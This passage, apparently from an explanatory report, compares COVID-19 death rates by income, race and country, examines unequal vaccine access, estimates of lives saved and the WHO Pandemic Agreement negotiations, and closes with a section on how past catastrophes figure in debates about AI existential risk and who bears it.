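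The countries with the greatest losses were mostly middle-income. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that deaths over the two years were 97% above normal in Peru and about 50% above normal in Ecuador and Bolivia. *Global age-sex-specific mortality* found the highest death rate in Bulgaria. Only New Zealand and Barbados had fewer deaths than expected in both years, and both are islands, like American Samoa in 1918.

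*Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which combined results for 79 countries, found a clearer advantage for rich countries. It reported about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income countries and 133 in lower-middle-income ones. The review could include only countries with existing studies, so it provides very little evidence about the poorest.

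### Why the poorest countries had few recorded deaths

The main reason is that their populations were young. The infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, rose steeply with age. In a 2020 study of mostly rich countries, the economist Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated it at 0.4% for people aged 55, 1.4% at 65, 4.6% at 75 and 15% at 85. About 3% of people in sub-Saharan Africa are over 65, compared with almost 30% in Japan.

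*Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) adjusted fatality rates from rich countries for each region's mix of ages and sexes and for how common certain illnesses were. The predicted rate was 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

But those predictions assumed that African patients would receive the care available in rich countries. Ghisolfi and colleagues therefore adjusted them a second time, based on how often children in each region died of another respiratory virus. This raised the predicted rate for western sub-Saharan Africa to 0.37%. Poor medical care cancelled much of the advantage of a young population.

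Missing records also made the toll look smaller. In the decade to 2023, 43 of the 47 countries in the African region provided WHO with no cause-of-death data or only very low-quality data. *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries* found only five usable studies from low-income countries. One, in Yemen, estimated deaths by identifying new graves and measuring how far burial grounds had grown.

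A study in Zambia shows how many deaths an official count could miss. In the summer of 2020, Lawrence Mwananyanda and colleagues tested 364 bodies at the main mortuary in Lusaka and found the virus in about one in six. Most of the infected had died outside hospital, and none of those had been tested while alive. Some of the infected may have died of other causes, but Zambia's official toll at the time made COVID-19 deaths appear rare.

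Researchers have proposed other reasons for Africa's low toll, including early lockdowns, time spent outdoors, few nursing homes, less obesity and immunity from related infections. Lockdowns may have delayed the spread but did not stop it. Hannah Lewis and colleagues (2022) reviewed blood surveys and estimated that about 65% of Africans had antibodies by the third quarter of 2021, when few had been vaccinated, so low exposure can't explain the low toll. Each of the other explanations could account for part of it, but nobody has measured how much, and the toll may look low partly because deaths went unrecorded.

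### A higher risk at the same age

A young population lowered a country's overall COVID-19 death rate, but people in younger countries often faced a higher risk of dying than people of the same age elsewhere. An early comparison of 26 countries, *COVID-19 Age-Mortality Curves Are Flatter in Developing Countries*, found that people aged 70 or over made up 87% of reported COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries but only 37% in low- and middle-income ones. A later study of 64 countries, *COVID-19 Age-Mortality Curves for 2020 Are Flatter in Developing Countries*, found that people under 65 made up 11% of official deaths in high-income countries, 40% in upper-middle-income countries and 54% in lower-middle-income ones.

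Poor countries have fewer old people, but Demombynes and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference. Officials were probably not just missing deaths among the elderly, because people under 65 also made up 37% of excess deaths in upper-middle-income countries, a measure that does not depend on diagnosis.

*Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues, 2022) measured the risk more directly by combining death counts with antibody surveys, which show how many people have been infected. At a given age, an infected person in a developing country was roughly twice as likely to die as one in a rich country. Across all ages, the typical infection fatality rate was about 0.5% in both, because developing countries' younger populations roughly offset their worse care.

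They also found that older people in developing countries were about as likely to be infected as younger adults. In many rich countries, older people were better able to keep away from others. *The Younger Age Profile of COVID-19 Deaths in Developing Countries* (2020) linked deaths at younger ages to crowded homes and informal work, which suggests that working-age adults were also catching the virus more often. Researchers at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) added that Latin American patients had less access to intensive care and that more of those under retirement age were already ill.

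### Testing the forecast from 1918

Murray and colleagues forecast that 96% of deaths in a pandemic would occur in the developing world. During COVID-19, about 85% of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 occurred outside high-income countries, according to WHO's figures. These countries have almost exactly the same share of the world's population, so their crude death rate was about the same as that of rich countries, whereas the forecast implied a rate four times that of rich countries.

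Uncounted deaths are unlikely to explain this. High-income countries had about 2.2 million excess deaths, most of them recorded in reliable registers. For these to be only 4% of the total, the rest of the world would have to have had about 54 million, more than four times WHO's estimate for those countries. India's toll is uncertain, but the developing countries' share would be between 83% and 87% at either end of its estimated range.

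Age explains most of the failure. Levin and colleagues found that infected people in developing countries were twice as likely to die as infected people of the same age in rich countries. At that risk, if developing countries had the same mix of ages and the same infection rates as rich ones, they would have had about 92% of the deaths. Higher infection rates would have brought the share even closer to 96%. This calculation is rough, and most of the data came from places such as India and Latin America, which may not represent Africa or East Asia.

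Msemburi and colleagues explain that a complete age-standardised comparison is impossible because many countries have no reliable excess death counts by age. Where the data exist, income seems to have protected people. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.69 between age-adjusted excess mortality and national income per head. A value of −1 would mean a richer country always had a lower death rate than a poorer one. Age adjustment barely changed the ranking of the countries he studied, but most countries with records this detailed have fairly old populations. Adjustment would matter far more in a comparison of Italy, which has an old population, with Uganda, which has a young one.

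Murray and colleagues were therefore right that poverty would raise the risk of death at a given age, but their forecast does not match the distribution of COVID-19 deaths. However, they were forecasting the effects of a virus that killed young adults. COVID-19 was also much milder. Msemburi and colleagues estimated its excess deaths at 0.06% of the world's population in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021, compared with about 1% for the 1918 pandemic. As a general guide, the forecast was mistaken in assuming that the same people would be vulnerable to the next virus.

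### Race, work and income

Within countries, the poor were rarely protected by being much younger than the rich, and the gaps were easier to see. The table gives age-adjusted ratios from the first year of the pandemic. The American ratios are based on death certificates analysed by Farida Ahmad and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the British ones come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Mexican ratio is from a study of social security records by Eva Arceo-Gomez and colleagues (2022).

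| Country | Groups compared | Death-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Native American and white people | 2.6 |
| United States | Hispanic and white people | 2.3 |
| United States | Black and white people | 2.1 |
| England and Wales | Black and white people | more than 4 |
| England and Wales | Men in the least skilled jobs and all working-age men | 2.1 |
| England | Most and least deprived areas | 2.2 |
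| Mexico | Lowest-paid and highest-paid tenths | about 5 |

The groups differ in size and the studies cover different months, so the ratios are not directly comparable. The Mexican study leaves out informal workers, who are more than half of the workforce and generally poorer, so the national gap may have been wider.

The gap also varied with age, which a single ratio doesn't show. Mary Bassett and colleagues (2020) found that Black Americans aged 35 to 44 were dying at about nine times the rate of white Americans of that age, while the ratio was much smaller among older people. As with child deaths in poor countries, the ratio was highest in the groups least likely to die, but most of the extra deaths were still among older people.

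Some of the differences by race reflect where people live and what jobs they do. In England and Wales, the ONS found that Black people were more than 4 times as likely as White people to die of COVID-19, and 1.9 times as likely after it adjusted for region, deprivation, household and health. The adjusted figure may understate the full effect of race, because if discrimination in housing or hiring put people in crowded districts and risky jobs, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

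Education also made a large difference in the United States. Justin Feldman and Mary Bassett (2021) calculated that adult COVID-19 deaths in 2020 would have been 48% lower if everyone had died at the rate of white college graduates of the same age.

### From crowded homes to hospital

In Michigan, most of the gap in deaths between Black residents and other residents came from unequal infection. Black residents were 14% of the population, 35% of confirmed cases and at least 40% of deaths. They were therefore about 3.3 times as likely as other residents to have a confirmed infection, and those with one were about 1.2 times as likely to die as other confirmed patients. Multiplying the two gives a death-rate ratio of about 4. Few people could get a test at the time, so the split between infection and later death is approximate, but Jon Zelner and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion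 from detailed records for the state.

Work was one cause of unequal infection. In an American survey from before the pandemic, 62% of the best-paid quarter of workers and 9% of the worst-paid quarter could work from home. About 30% of white workers could, compared with 20% of Black workers and 16% of Hispanic workers. Yea-Hung Chen and colleagues (2021) found that in the first months of the pandemic, deaths were 22% above normal among working-age Californians and 39% above normal among those who worked in food and agriculture. These workers included cooks and farm labourers, whom the state had classed as essential.

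Workers who caught the virus could then carry it home. In England, 24% of Bangladeshi households were overcrowded, compared with 2% of white British ones, and Bangladeshi households were more likely to include grandparents. An infected bus driver who shared a bedroom could not isolate at home. The effect of housing was most obvious in Mumbai, where Anup Malani and colleagues tested the blood of almost 7,000 people in July 2020. About 54% of people living in slums had antibodies, compared with 16% of people in other parts of the same districts.

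Prisoners could not avoid crowding. In June 2020, the five largest known clusters of infection in the United States were in prisons and jails, according to *Does “AI” stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?* (Leslie and colleagues, 2021). The federal prison system used an algorithm designed to predict reoffending to help decide whom to release to home confinement. Leslie and colleagues argue that the tool's racial bias made Black prisoners more likely to remain in prison and be infected, but they do not estimate how many infections this caused.

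Once infected, poorer people were more likely to become seriously ill, because diabetes, lung disease and heart disease were more common among them. Leslie and colleagues also mention "weathering", the premature ageing of people who live under constant stress. Both help explain why people could have an old person's risk at 50.

The evidence on unequal treatment is mixed. Eboni Price-Haywood and colleagues (2020) found that Black people made up 31% of the regular patients in a Louisiana hospital system, but 77% of those admitted with COVID-19 and 71% of those who died. Once admitted, they were no more likely to die than white patients with similar characteristics. Unequal hospital care therefore cannot have been the main cause of the disparity in deaths there, although some patients may have arrived later than they should have.

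In Brazil, by contrast, Pedro Baqui and colleagues (2020) found that Black hospital patients had a 32% higher risk of death than white patients, and mixed-race patients had a 45% higher risk. About three-quarters of the population relied on the public health system, which had only half of the country's intensive care beds. Which hospital a patient could get into may therefore have mattered more in Brazil than in Louisiana.

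Doctors used pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure blood oxygen, to decide which COVID-19 patients needed admission or extra oxygen. These devices are less accurate on dark skin. Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) found that when an oximeter gave a reassuring reading, about 12% of Black patients had dangerously low oxygen, compared with 4% of white patients.

### How the gaps changed

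The unequal pattern of spring 2020 did not last in every country. In the United States, the age-adjusted gaps between white people and Black, Hispanic and Native American people narrowed in 2021, and in parts of 2022 Black and white Americans died at about the same rate. This was partly because the virus had moved from large cities into rural areas with mostly white populations. Many people in the groups it struck first had also acquired some immunity, and vaccination differed by region and politics. The gaps narrowed partly because death rates rose among white Americans, so the change is poor evidence that the original disadvantages had gone.

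The unequal burden of COVID-19 is clearer by income than by race. Hannes Schwandt and colleagues (2022) compared life expectancy in the richest and poorest neighbourhoods of California. The gap grew from 11.5 years in 2019 to 14.7 in 2020 and 15.5 in 2021, while the racial gap in COVID-19 deaths was shrinking nationally.

In England, the differences in death rates between ethnic groups changed sharply in the second wave, in the winter of 2020–21. According to the ONS, Bangladeshi men died at 3 times the rate of white British men in the first wave and 5 times the rate in the second. For men of Black African origin, the ratio fell from 3.7 to about half that. Such large changes suggest that inherited differences were not the main cause. By 2022 the ONS no longer found a significantly higher death rate in any ethnic minority.

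The burden also moved between countries. Msemburi and colleagues observe that in 2021 the virus spread through very populous countries that had been only lightly affected until then. During the worst of India's wave that spring, deaths across WHO's South-East Asia region were more than double the normal number. A comparison of countries at the end of 2020 would have made India look lightly affected.

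### Lost income and schooling

Many people who escaped the virus lost their livelihoods. Raj Chetty and colleagues found that by mid-April 2020 employment had fallen by about 37% among the worst-paid quarter of American workers and 14% among the best-paid. The World Bank estimated that the poorest 40% of the world's people lost 4% of their income in 2020, twice the percentage lost by the richest fifth. The number of people in extreme poverty rose by about 70 million.

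The finances of the wealthy recovered quickly. LittleSis, an advocacy group, reported that New York State's 118 billionaires became 8.6% richer between 18 March and 15 May 2020. The starting date exaggerates the gain because share prices were then close to their lowest point.

Governments with enough money could prevent much of the hardship. In the United States, the poverty rate after taxes and benefits fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2021, because Congress sent cash to most households and extended unemployment pay. The rate rose to 12.4% in 2022 after most of this help ended. Poor countries could not borrow on that scale, so a similar loss of work did more damage there.

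School closures were also unequal in length and effect. Uganda's schools were fully or partly closed for almost two years. Dutch schools closed for only eight weeks, and nearly every home had a good internet connection, but Per Engzell and colleagues (2021) still found that pupils learned little or nothing while at home. The loss was up to 60% larger for children whose parents had little education. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) reviewed 42 studies from 15 countries and estimated that the average pupil lost about a third of a school year's learning, and that poorer children lost more. None of the 15 was a low-income country, so the evidence largely leaves out the children who missed the most school.

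## Who got COVID-19 vaccines, and when

For most of 2020 no country had a COVID-19 vaccine, so vaccines could not affect who died. Britain gave the first dose outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020. For much of the next year, there were far fewer doses than people who needed them.

Unequal access to a remedy can create inequality that the hazard alone would not. Suppose a virus would kill 200 people per 100,000 in each of two countries, but one gets enough vaccine to prevent 60% of those deaths and the other only enough to prevent 5%. Their death rates are then 80 and 190 per 100,000, so the second country's rate is more than twice the first's, even though the vaccine harmed nobody.

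Timing matters as well as quantity, because a dose that arrives after a wave of infection cannot prevent the deaths in that wave.

### Why poorer countries waited

Rich governments started buying vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. They used advance purchase agreements, in which a government commits money early and accepts the risk that the vaccine will fail in exchange for priority access to doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo (2020) counted orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved 51% of them. Some had ordered several times what they needed because they expected some vaccines to fail.

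This money also helped create the supply. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing, making and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion, including $42.7 billion in advance purchases. Few poorer governments could risk money on that scale. Many relied on COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme set up in 2020 by WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. Donors paid for the doses it supplied to 92 poorer countries, but much of their money came after rich countries had signed their own contracts.

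COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections surged at home in one of the worst waves of the pandemic, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. The United States gave its own orders priority for scarce manufacturing supplies, and the European Union required export licences, which Italy used to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. India's ban did far more damage to poorer countries than these US and European restrictions did.

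In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Supporters argued that more companies could then make vaccines. Opponents, including the European Union and the drug industry, replied that patents had encouraged investment in the vaccines and that the real shortages were of ingredients, skilled staff and know-how. The organization's members agreed on a much narrower waiver in June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce, so nobody knows what an early waiver would have achieved. Moderna's case suggests that permission to copy a vaccine was not enough. The company promised in October 2020 not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing methods, and no other company brought a copy to market in 2021.

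COVAX made its first delivery to Africa on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain's first dose. It had hoped to deliver about 2 billion doses by the end of the year but delivered just over 900 million. Many of the later doses were donations from rich countries, which often arrived at short notice and close to expiry. According to UNICEF, which handled the deliveries, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because they would soon expire.

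By then, getting doses from the airport to people was becoming a bigger problem than supply. Hesitancy contributed, but it was not unique to poor countries. Julio Solís Arce and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys in which 80% of people in ten low- and middle-income countries said they would take a vaccine, compared with 65% in the United States. Distance could matter more than hesitancy. Niccolò Meriggi and colleagues (2024) found that people in remote villages in Sierra Leone had to travel an average of three and a half hours each way to a vaccination centre. When mobile teams visited, the share of villagers who were vaccinated rose by about 26 percentage points within three days.

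### Coverage in 2021 and 2022

Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, found that high- and upper-middle-income countries, which have about half of the world's people, accounted for more than 80% of the doses given worldwide in the first seven months. The table's first column of figures comes from their paper, and the second, which excludes China, comes from Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022).

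| Income group | Doses per 100 people, 1 October 2021 | Fully vaccinated, 8 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| High | more than 100 | 69% |
| Upper-middle | more than 100 | 50% |
| Lower-middle | just over 40 | 30% |
| Low | 3.6 | 3.6% |

A year after the first COVID-19 vaccination, a person in a high-income country was about 19 times as likely to be fully vaccinated as a person in a low-income one. Rich countries were already giving third doses.

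The gap later narrowed. By 1 October 2022, 77% of people in high- and upper-middle-income countries had completed a first course, compared with 50% in lower-middle- and low-income countries. That 50% mostly reflects populous lower-middle-income countries such as India. Gozzi and colleagues found that only one in ten low-income countries had reached WHO's end-of-2021 target of 40% coverage. By then, the Delta wave had passed and a large share of the people still waiting for a vaccine had already caught the virus.

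### Deaths averted in the first year

Watson and his colleagues at Imperial College London produced the best-known estimate of how many lives the vaccines saved. They modeled how the virus spreads between age groups and fitted the model to the deaths in each of 185 countries and territories. From this they estimated how easily the virus was spreading in each place over time, apart from the effects of immunity. They then reran the model with the same rates of spread but no vaccines, and counted the extra deaths.

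Vaccines averted an estimated 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021, according to a model fitted to officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Fitting the model to excess deaths instead raised the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63% of the 31.4 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The choice of death count matters most where records are poorest. In low-income countries, the estimate was about 20,000 deaths averted using reported deaths and 180,000 using excess deaths.

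Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines averted 7.4 million deaths in the countries COVAX supported, or 41% of the deaths that would have occurred there without vaccines. This percentage can't safely be compared with the worldwide 63%. If both covered the same period, only about 1.1 million people would have died that year in all other countries, but the United States, Brazil, Russia and Mexico together reported more deaths than that. The total for COVAX countries probably includes deaths from before vaccination began.

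Deaths averted per person and per dose, again based on excess deaths, are a better guide to the inequality.

| Income group | Deaths averted per 10,000 people | Deaths averted per 10,000 doses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 66 | 46 |
| Upper-middle | 37 | 34 |
| Lower-middle | 22 | 30 |
| Low | 2.7 | 26 |

Vaccines averted about 24 times as many deaths per person in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but less than twice as many per dose. Most of the gap came from high-income countries giving more doses per person. Each dose was also more useful there because populations were older and the vaccines were often better.

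Watson and colleagues also estimated how many deaths resulted from missing two vaccination targets. COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the countries it supported by the end of 2021. Meeting that target would have averted another 157,000 deaths, about 82,000 of them in low-income countries. Meeting WHO's 40% target in every country would have averted about 600,000 more deaths, including 200,000 in low-income countries.

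Those 200,000 deaths have been reported as two very different percentages. Imperial College announced that meeting the target could have prevented about one in five COVID-19 deaths in low-income countries, which is 200,000 divided by the 1.09 million people who died there (18%). The study itself reports that vaccines would have averted 111% more deaths in those countries, which is 200,000 divided by the 180,000 deaths that vaccines actually averted. The second percentage is so large mainly because these countries had received so little vaccine. Worldwide, meeting the target would have raised the number of deaths averted by only 3%.

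The model's main weakness is its assumption that, without vaccines, governments and the public would have behaved exactly as they did with them. Britain and other countries lifted restrictions because most adults were protected, and would probably have kept or restored some of them if hospitals had been filling up. The assumption therefore exaggerates the number of deaths averted, especially in rich countries that reopened early. Benjamin and colleagues keep the same assumption in their 2026 study, so their much-quoted estimates of economic returns do not independently support Watson's figures.

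### Would fairer sharing have saved more lives?

Gozzi and colleagues modelled 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries from October 2020 to October 2021. They estimated that if each had vaccinated people as fast as the United States, 54% to 94% of COVID-19 deaths would have been prevented, depending on the country. In Indonesia, that would have been about 149,000 deaths.

They also tested an earlier start without any extra doses. If the countries had begun on the same day as the United States, each would have avoided 6–50% of its deaths. Morocco would have benefited the most, because it had a fairly large supply and began about two months late. Zambia began four months late but had so few doses that starting earlier would have helped much less.

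The 20 countries would have had to cut transmission by a further 15–70% for four months to save as many lives through other measures as vaccination at the American rate would have saved. Few could have sustained restrictions that severe. But the vaccination scenario assumes extra doses without reducing any other country's supply. It therefore shows what the 20 countries lost by lacking a supply like America's, not how many lives a different division of the existing supply would have saved.

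In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) modeled dividing a fixed supply of COVID-19 vaccines differently among countries. In their fullest sharing scenario, 152 countries pool every dose from the start of 2021 and distribute them according to how many people in each country are still unvaccinated. This reduces deaths by 1.3 million, or 13%, by the end of the year. Deaths fall by 39% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income countries, but rise by 22% in high-income countries if people there behave as they actually did.

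If rich countries had waited to share doses until they had offered two to everyone over 40, most of the benefit would have disappeared, because the virus would already have spread widely elsewhere. Giving priority to older people worldwide would have sent more doses to rich countries. Their deaths would have risen by 16% instead of 22%, and deaths in low-income countries would have fallen by 30% instead of 39%.

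Moore and colleagues found much larger benefits if rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer, with global deaths falling from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. This result is less convincing because the model links new variants to the total number of infections, and this scenario has too few infections for Delta to arise. But Delta had already appeared in India by late 2020, before vaccination began there. The model also assumes that countries could have used the extra doses quickly, which many would have found difficult.

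A third estimate uses observed death rates instead of a simulated epidemic. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a working paper in which economists at the University of Southern California and Brown University studied 141 countries up to August 2021. They calculated that distributing vaccines equally would have saved another 670,000 lives.

The economists also found that equal distribution would have reduced the total monetary value of the lives saved, by $1.8 trillion. They based the value of a life on how much people in each country would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, which gave $9.4 million in Switzerland and $60,000 in Afghanistan. Afghans can pay less because they are poorer, so the calculation is a weak argument against giving them vaccines. But it shows how a cost-benefit analysis can favour an unequal distribution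 even when more people die as a result.

Despite the delays, COVAX had supplied almost 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023. Gavi estimated that the scheme had averted 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022. This is lower than Watson's 7.4 million, although it covers a longer period, because it includes only the doses that COVAX supplied. Watson's figure includes every dose given in those countries, and India made most of its own. Gavi helped organise COVAX, so its estimate is not disinterested.

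### A much lower estimate

All these figures would be too high if vaccines saved far fewer lives than Watson and colleagues estimated. In 2025, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimated in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* that vaccines averted 2.5 million deaths worldwide up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Only about 1.1 million of these deaths were averted before the Omicron variant spread at the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues' estimate for almost the same pre-Omicron period, based on reported deaths, is 13 times as high.

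Instead of simulating an epidemic, Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied four numbers for each age group:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have been infected × infection fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness

Modest disagreements about each number can greatly change the result. For example, take a million vaccinated people over 70. If 20% would have caught the virus, 3% of those would have died and the vaccine prevents 75% of deaths, it saves 4,500 lives. If the figures are 60%, 5% and 90%, it saves 27,000, six times as many.

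For the period before Omicron, Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that 20% of people would have been infected without vaccines and that vaccines were 75% effective against death. Watson's model implies far more infection. Benjamin and colleagues used its results to estimate that vaccines prevented 1.5 billion infections in the first year, equal to almost a fifth of the world's population. But this difference can't fully explain the gap between the estimates of deaths averted, because doubling the infected share to 40%, the top of the range that Ioannidis and colleagues tested, would add only about 1.1 million. Ioannidis and colleagues also used lower fatality rates, especially for older people, and suggest that Watson's were too high.

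Ioannidis and colleagues left out the benefit of slowing transmission, but this matters less than it might seem, because direct protection accounted for 79% of the deaths averted in Watson's model. Without the indirect benefit, that model would still estimate more than 15 million deaths averted.

Other research suggests that the true number of lives saved lies between the two estimates. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a study of 34 European countries and territories that found 1.6 million lives saved by March 2023, and another that found 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Together these exceed their own estimate for the entire world, although most of the world's people live elsewhere. In Watson's model, vaccines averted at least 4.3 million deaths in WHO's European region in one year. That region includes more countries than the European study did, but the difference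 is still hard to explain. The estimate from the working paper that used observed death rates, 2.4 million deaths averted in only eight months, also falls between the two.

If the lower estimate is right, unequal access also caused fewer deaths. Dividing Watson's estimate of 600,000 additional deaths averted by 13 would leave fewer than 50,000. That is probably too low for poor countries, because most of the data that Ioannidis and colleagues used came from rich countries, where infected people were less likely to die than infected people of the same age elsewhere. But most Africans had probably caught the virus by the third quarter of 2021, so doses arriving after that would have saved fewer lives than doses at the start of the year.

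These disputes matter less for estimates of relative inequality. If every dose saved a tenth as many lives as Watson and colleagues calculated, a country with a twentieth of the doses per person would still have received about a twentieth of the benefit. Ioannidis and colleagues also believe that probably only a minority of the lives saved were outside high-income countries, which have just 16% of the world's people. So the claim that poorer countries got much less protection is well supported, but the number of people who died as a result could be anywhere from tens of thousands to more than a million, depending on the model and on what counts as a fair distribution.

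### The case for national priority

There are serious arguments for the rich countries' behaviour, which critics called "vaccine nationalism". Most people think a government is entitled to do more for its own citizens than for strangers, because they elect it to protect them and pay for the vaccines through their taxes. Advance purchases also increased the total supply, and voters might have refused to fund them if they had to wait their turn. Rich countries had older populations, so their larger share of doses partly reflected greater need. In Moore's model, sharing equally would have left them worse off unless they had kept restrictions in place.

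The usual reply is that these arguments justify only limited priority. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2021) proposed that a government could keep doses until its COVID-19 death rate was no worse than that of a bad influenza season, and should then share the rest. Under this rule, a government could vaccinate its own pensioners before foreign ones, but could not vaccinate healthy students while nurses and pensioners abroad had no doses.

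The low estimate of lives saved strengthens this reply. Ioannidis and colleagues found that people over 60 accounted for 90% of the lives saved. They calculated that vaccination averted one death per 5,400 doses overall, but only about one per 100,000 doses among people under 30, if that age group received a sixth of all doses. Rich countries could therefore have given up many doses in mid-2021 with little loss of life. Moore and colleagues found that sharing doses would have kept much of its benefit even if countries had first vaccinated everyone over 65.

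Others argue that sharing was in rich countries' own interest. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* calculated that every dollar advanced economies spent on vaccinating poorer ones prevented $28 of losses at home, mainly because an outbreak abroad disrupts trade. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, looked for a way of sharing that self-interested governments would accept. The economic argument is plausible, but a single government can leave others to pay and still benefit from the recovery in trade. The claim that sharing would have prevented dangerous variants is harder to support, since nobody can tell whether a particular variant would have emerged anyway.

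### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, partly to prevent a repeat of 2021. Under its main vaccine provision, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of this donated and the rest affordably priced. WHO would distribute them according to need. Poorer countries would get a share of the first batches instead of waiting for a surplus, although 20% is well below their share of the world's population. The agreement asks governments to keep emergency trade restrictions proportionate and temporary, but does not prohibit export bans.

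In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to develop vaccines. Governments left the details of this exchange to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The annex was supposed to be ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2026, but negotiators needed more time.

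The main dispute is over what companies must promise before they use the data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries object that WHO could not then trace who had used a sequence or require anything in return. They could supply the data for a vaccine and still have no guarantee of receiving the vaccine. Countries that hosted vaccine trials in 2020 were in roughly the same position. Companies worry that contracts and negotiations would delay research in an emergency.

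Negotiators were also still working on basic definitions. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, describes a September meeting about which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Views had moved closer, but there was no consensus.

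After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Even if negotiators meet it, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, whose government and companies were central to developing the COVID-19 vaccines, has left WHO and did not join in adopting the agreement. So at the end of 2026, no binding global rule would stop rich countries from buying most of the first doses again.

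## How past catastrophes entered the argument over AI risk

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished existential risks from past catastrophes such as the world wars, the Black Death and influenza epidemics. He argued that these, however terrible for the people involved, had not changed the long-term fate of the species, so even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Much of the later writing on AI risk also measured losses for humanity as a whole, a standard by which the death of a fifth of Western Samoa's people from influenza hardly counts.

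People who object to this outlook often make three claims without distinguishing them: that an AI catastrophe would fall hardest on the weak, as earlier catastrophes did; that talk of a threat to "humanity" hides who would suffer; and that governments and researchers should deal with the harm AI is already doing before they worry about future disasters. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, as several writers in this debate do.

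### Existential for whom?

All three claims appear in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay by Singh and Vale that the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published around 2021. "Global South" loosely means the poorer and mostly once-colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Singh and Vale argue that a hazard becomes existential only when combined with exposure and vulnerability, and that both are higher in the South. Something that merely disrupts a rich country could therefore threaten people's survival in a poor one. They conclude that Southern populations already face risks from AI of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that others fear from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

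Their evidence comes from war, work and the environment. Richer countries have used drones and partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa. Western companies may replace call-centre workers in the Philippines with chatbots. Mining metals for computers and dumping old machines pollute poor countries.

These examples show that the harm is unequal, but not that it is nearly as large as extinction. Human pilots flew most of the drones that had killed civilians by then, and the Philippine outsourcing industry kept adding jobs until at least 2024. Losing a job can ruin a family with no welfare state to rely on, but Singh and Vale don't estimate how many people might die as a result. They blame colonial rule for the South's vulnerability without examining any particular catastrophe.

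Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at leading institutes in existential risk studies, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Most of its researchers were in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors paid for much of their work. One funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on AI risks by the end of 2021. Cremer and Kemp argued that such an unusual group should not decide for everyone else which risks are worth taking. When the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that "we" might steer humanity to safety, they asked who "we" was. They also complained that the field studied hazards and neglected exposure and vulnerability, which disaster researchers had treated as central for decades.

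Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to keep studying extinction, which they thought people with very different values could agree to avoid. They objected to the way the field spoke for humanity, so they called for more democracy rather than for putting present harms first. They wanted citizens' assemblies to judge the field's policy proposals, with delaying or halting dangerous AI among the options.

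The history in their paper is about how governments behave under threat. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the United States adopted sweeping surveillance and detention powers within 45 days. They also cite research finding that democracies prevent famines. But democracy mainly protects people who can vote. The United States was a democracy when it tested nuclear bombs at Bikini, whose people had no vote in American elections. So an assembly deciding whether to take a risk with AI would have to include people from the countries exposed to that risk.

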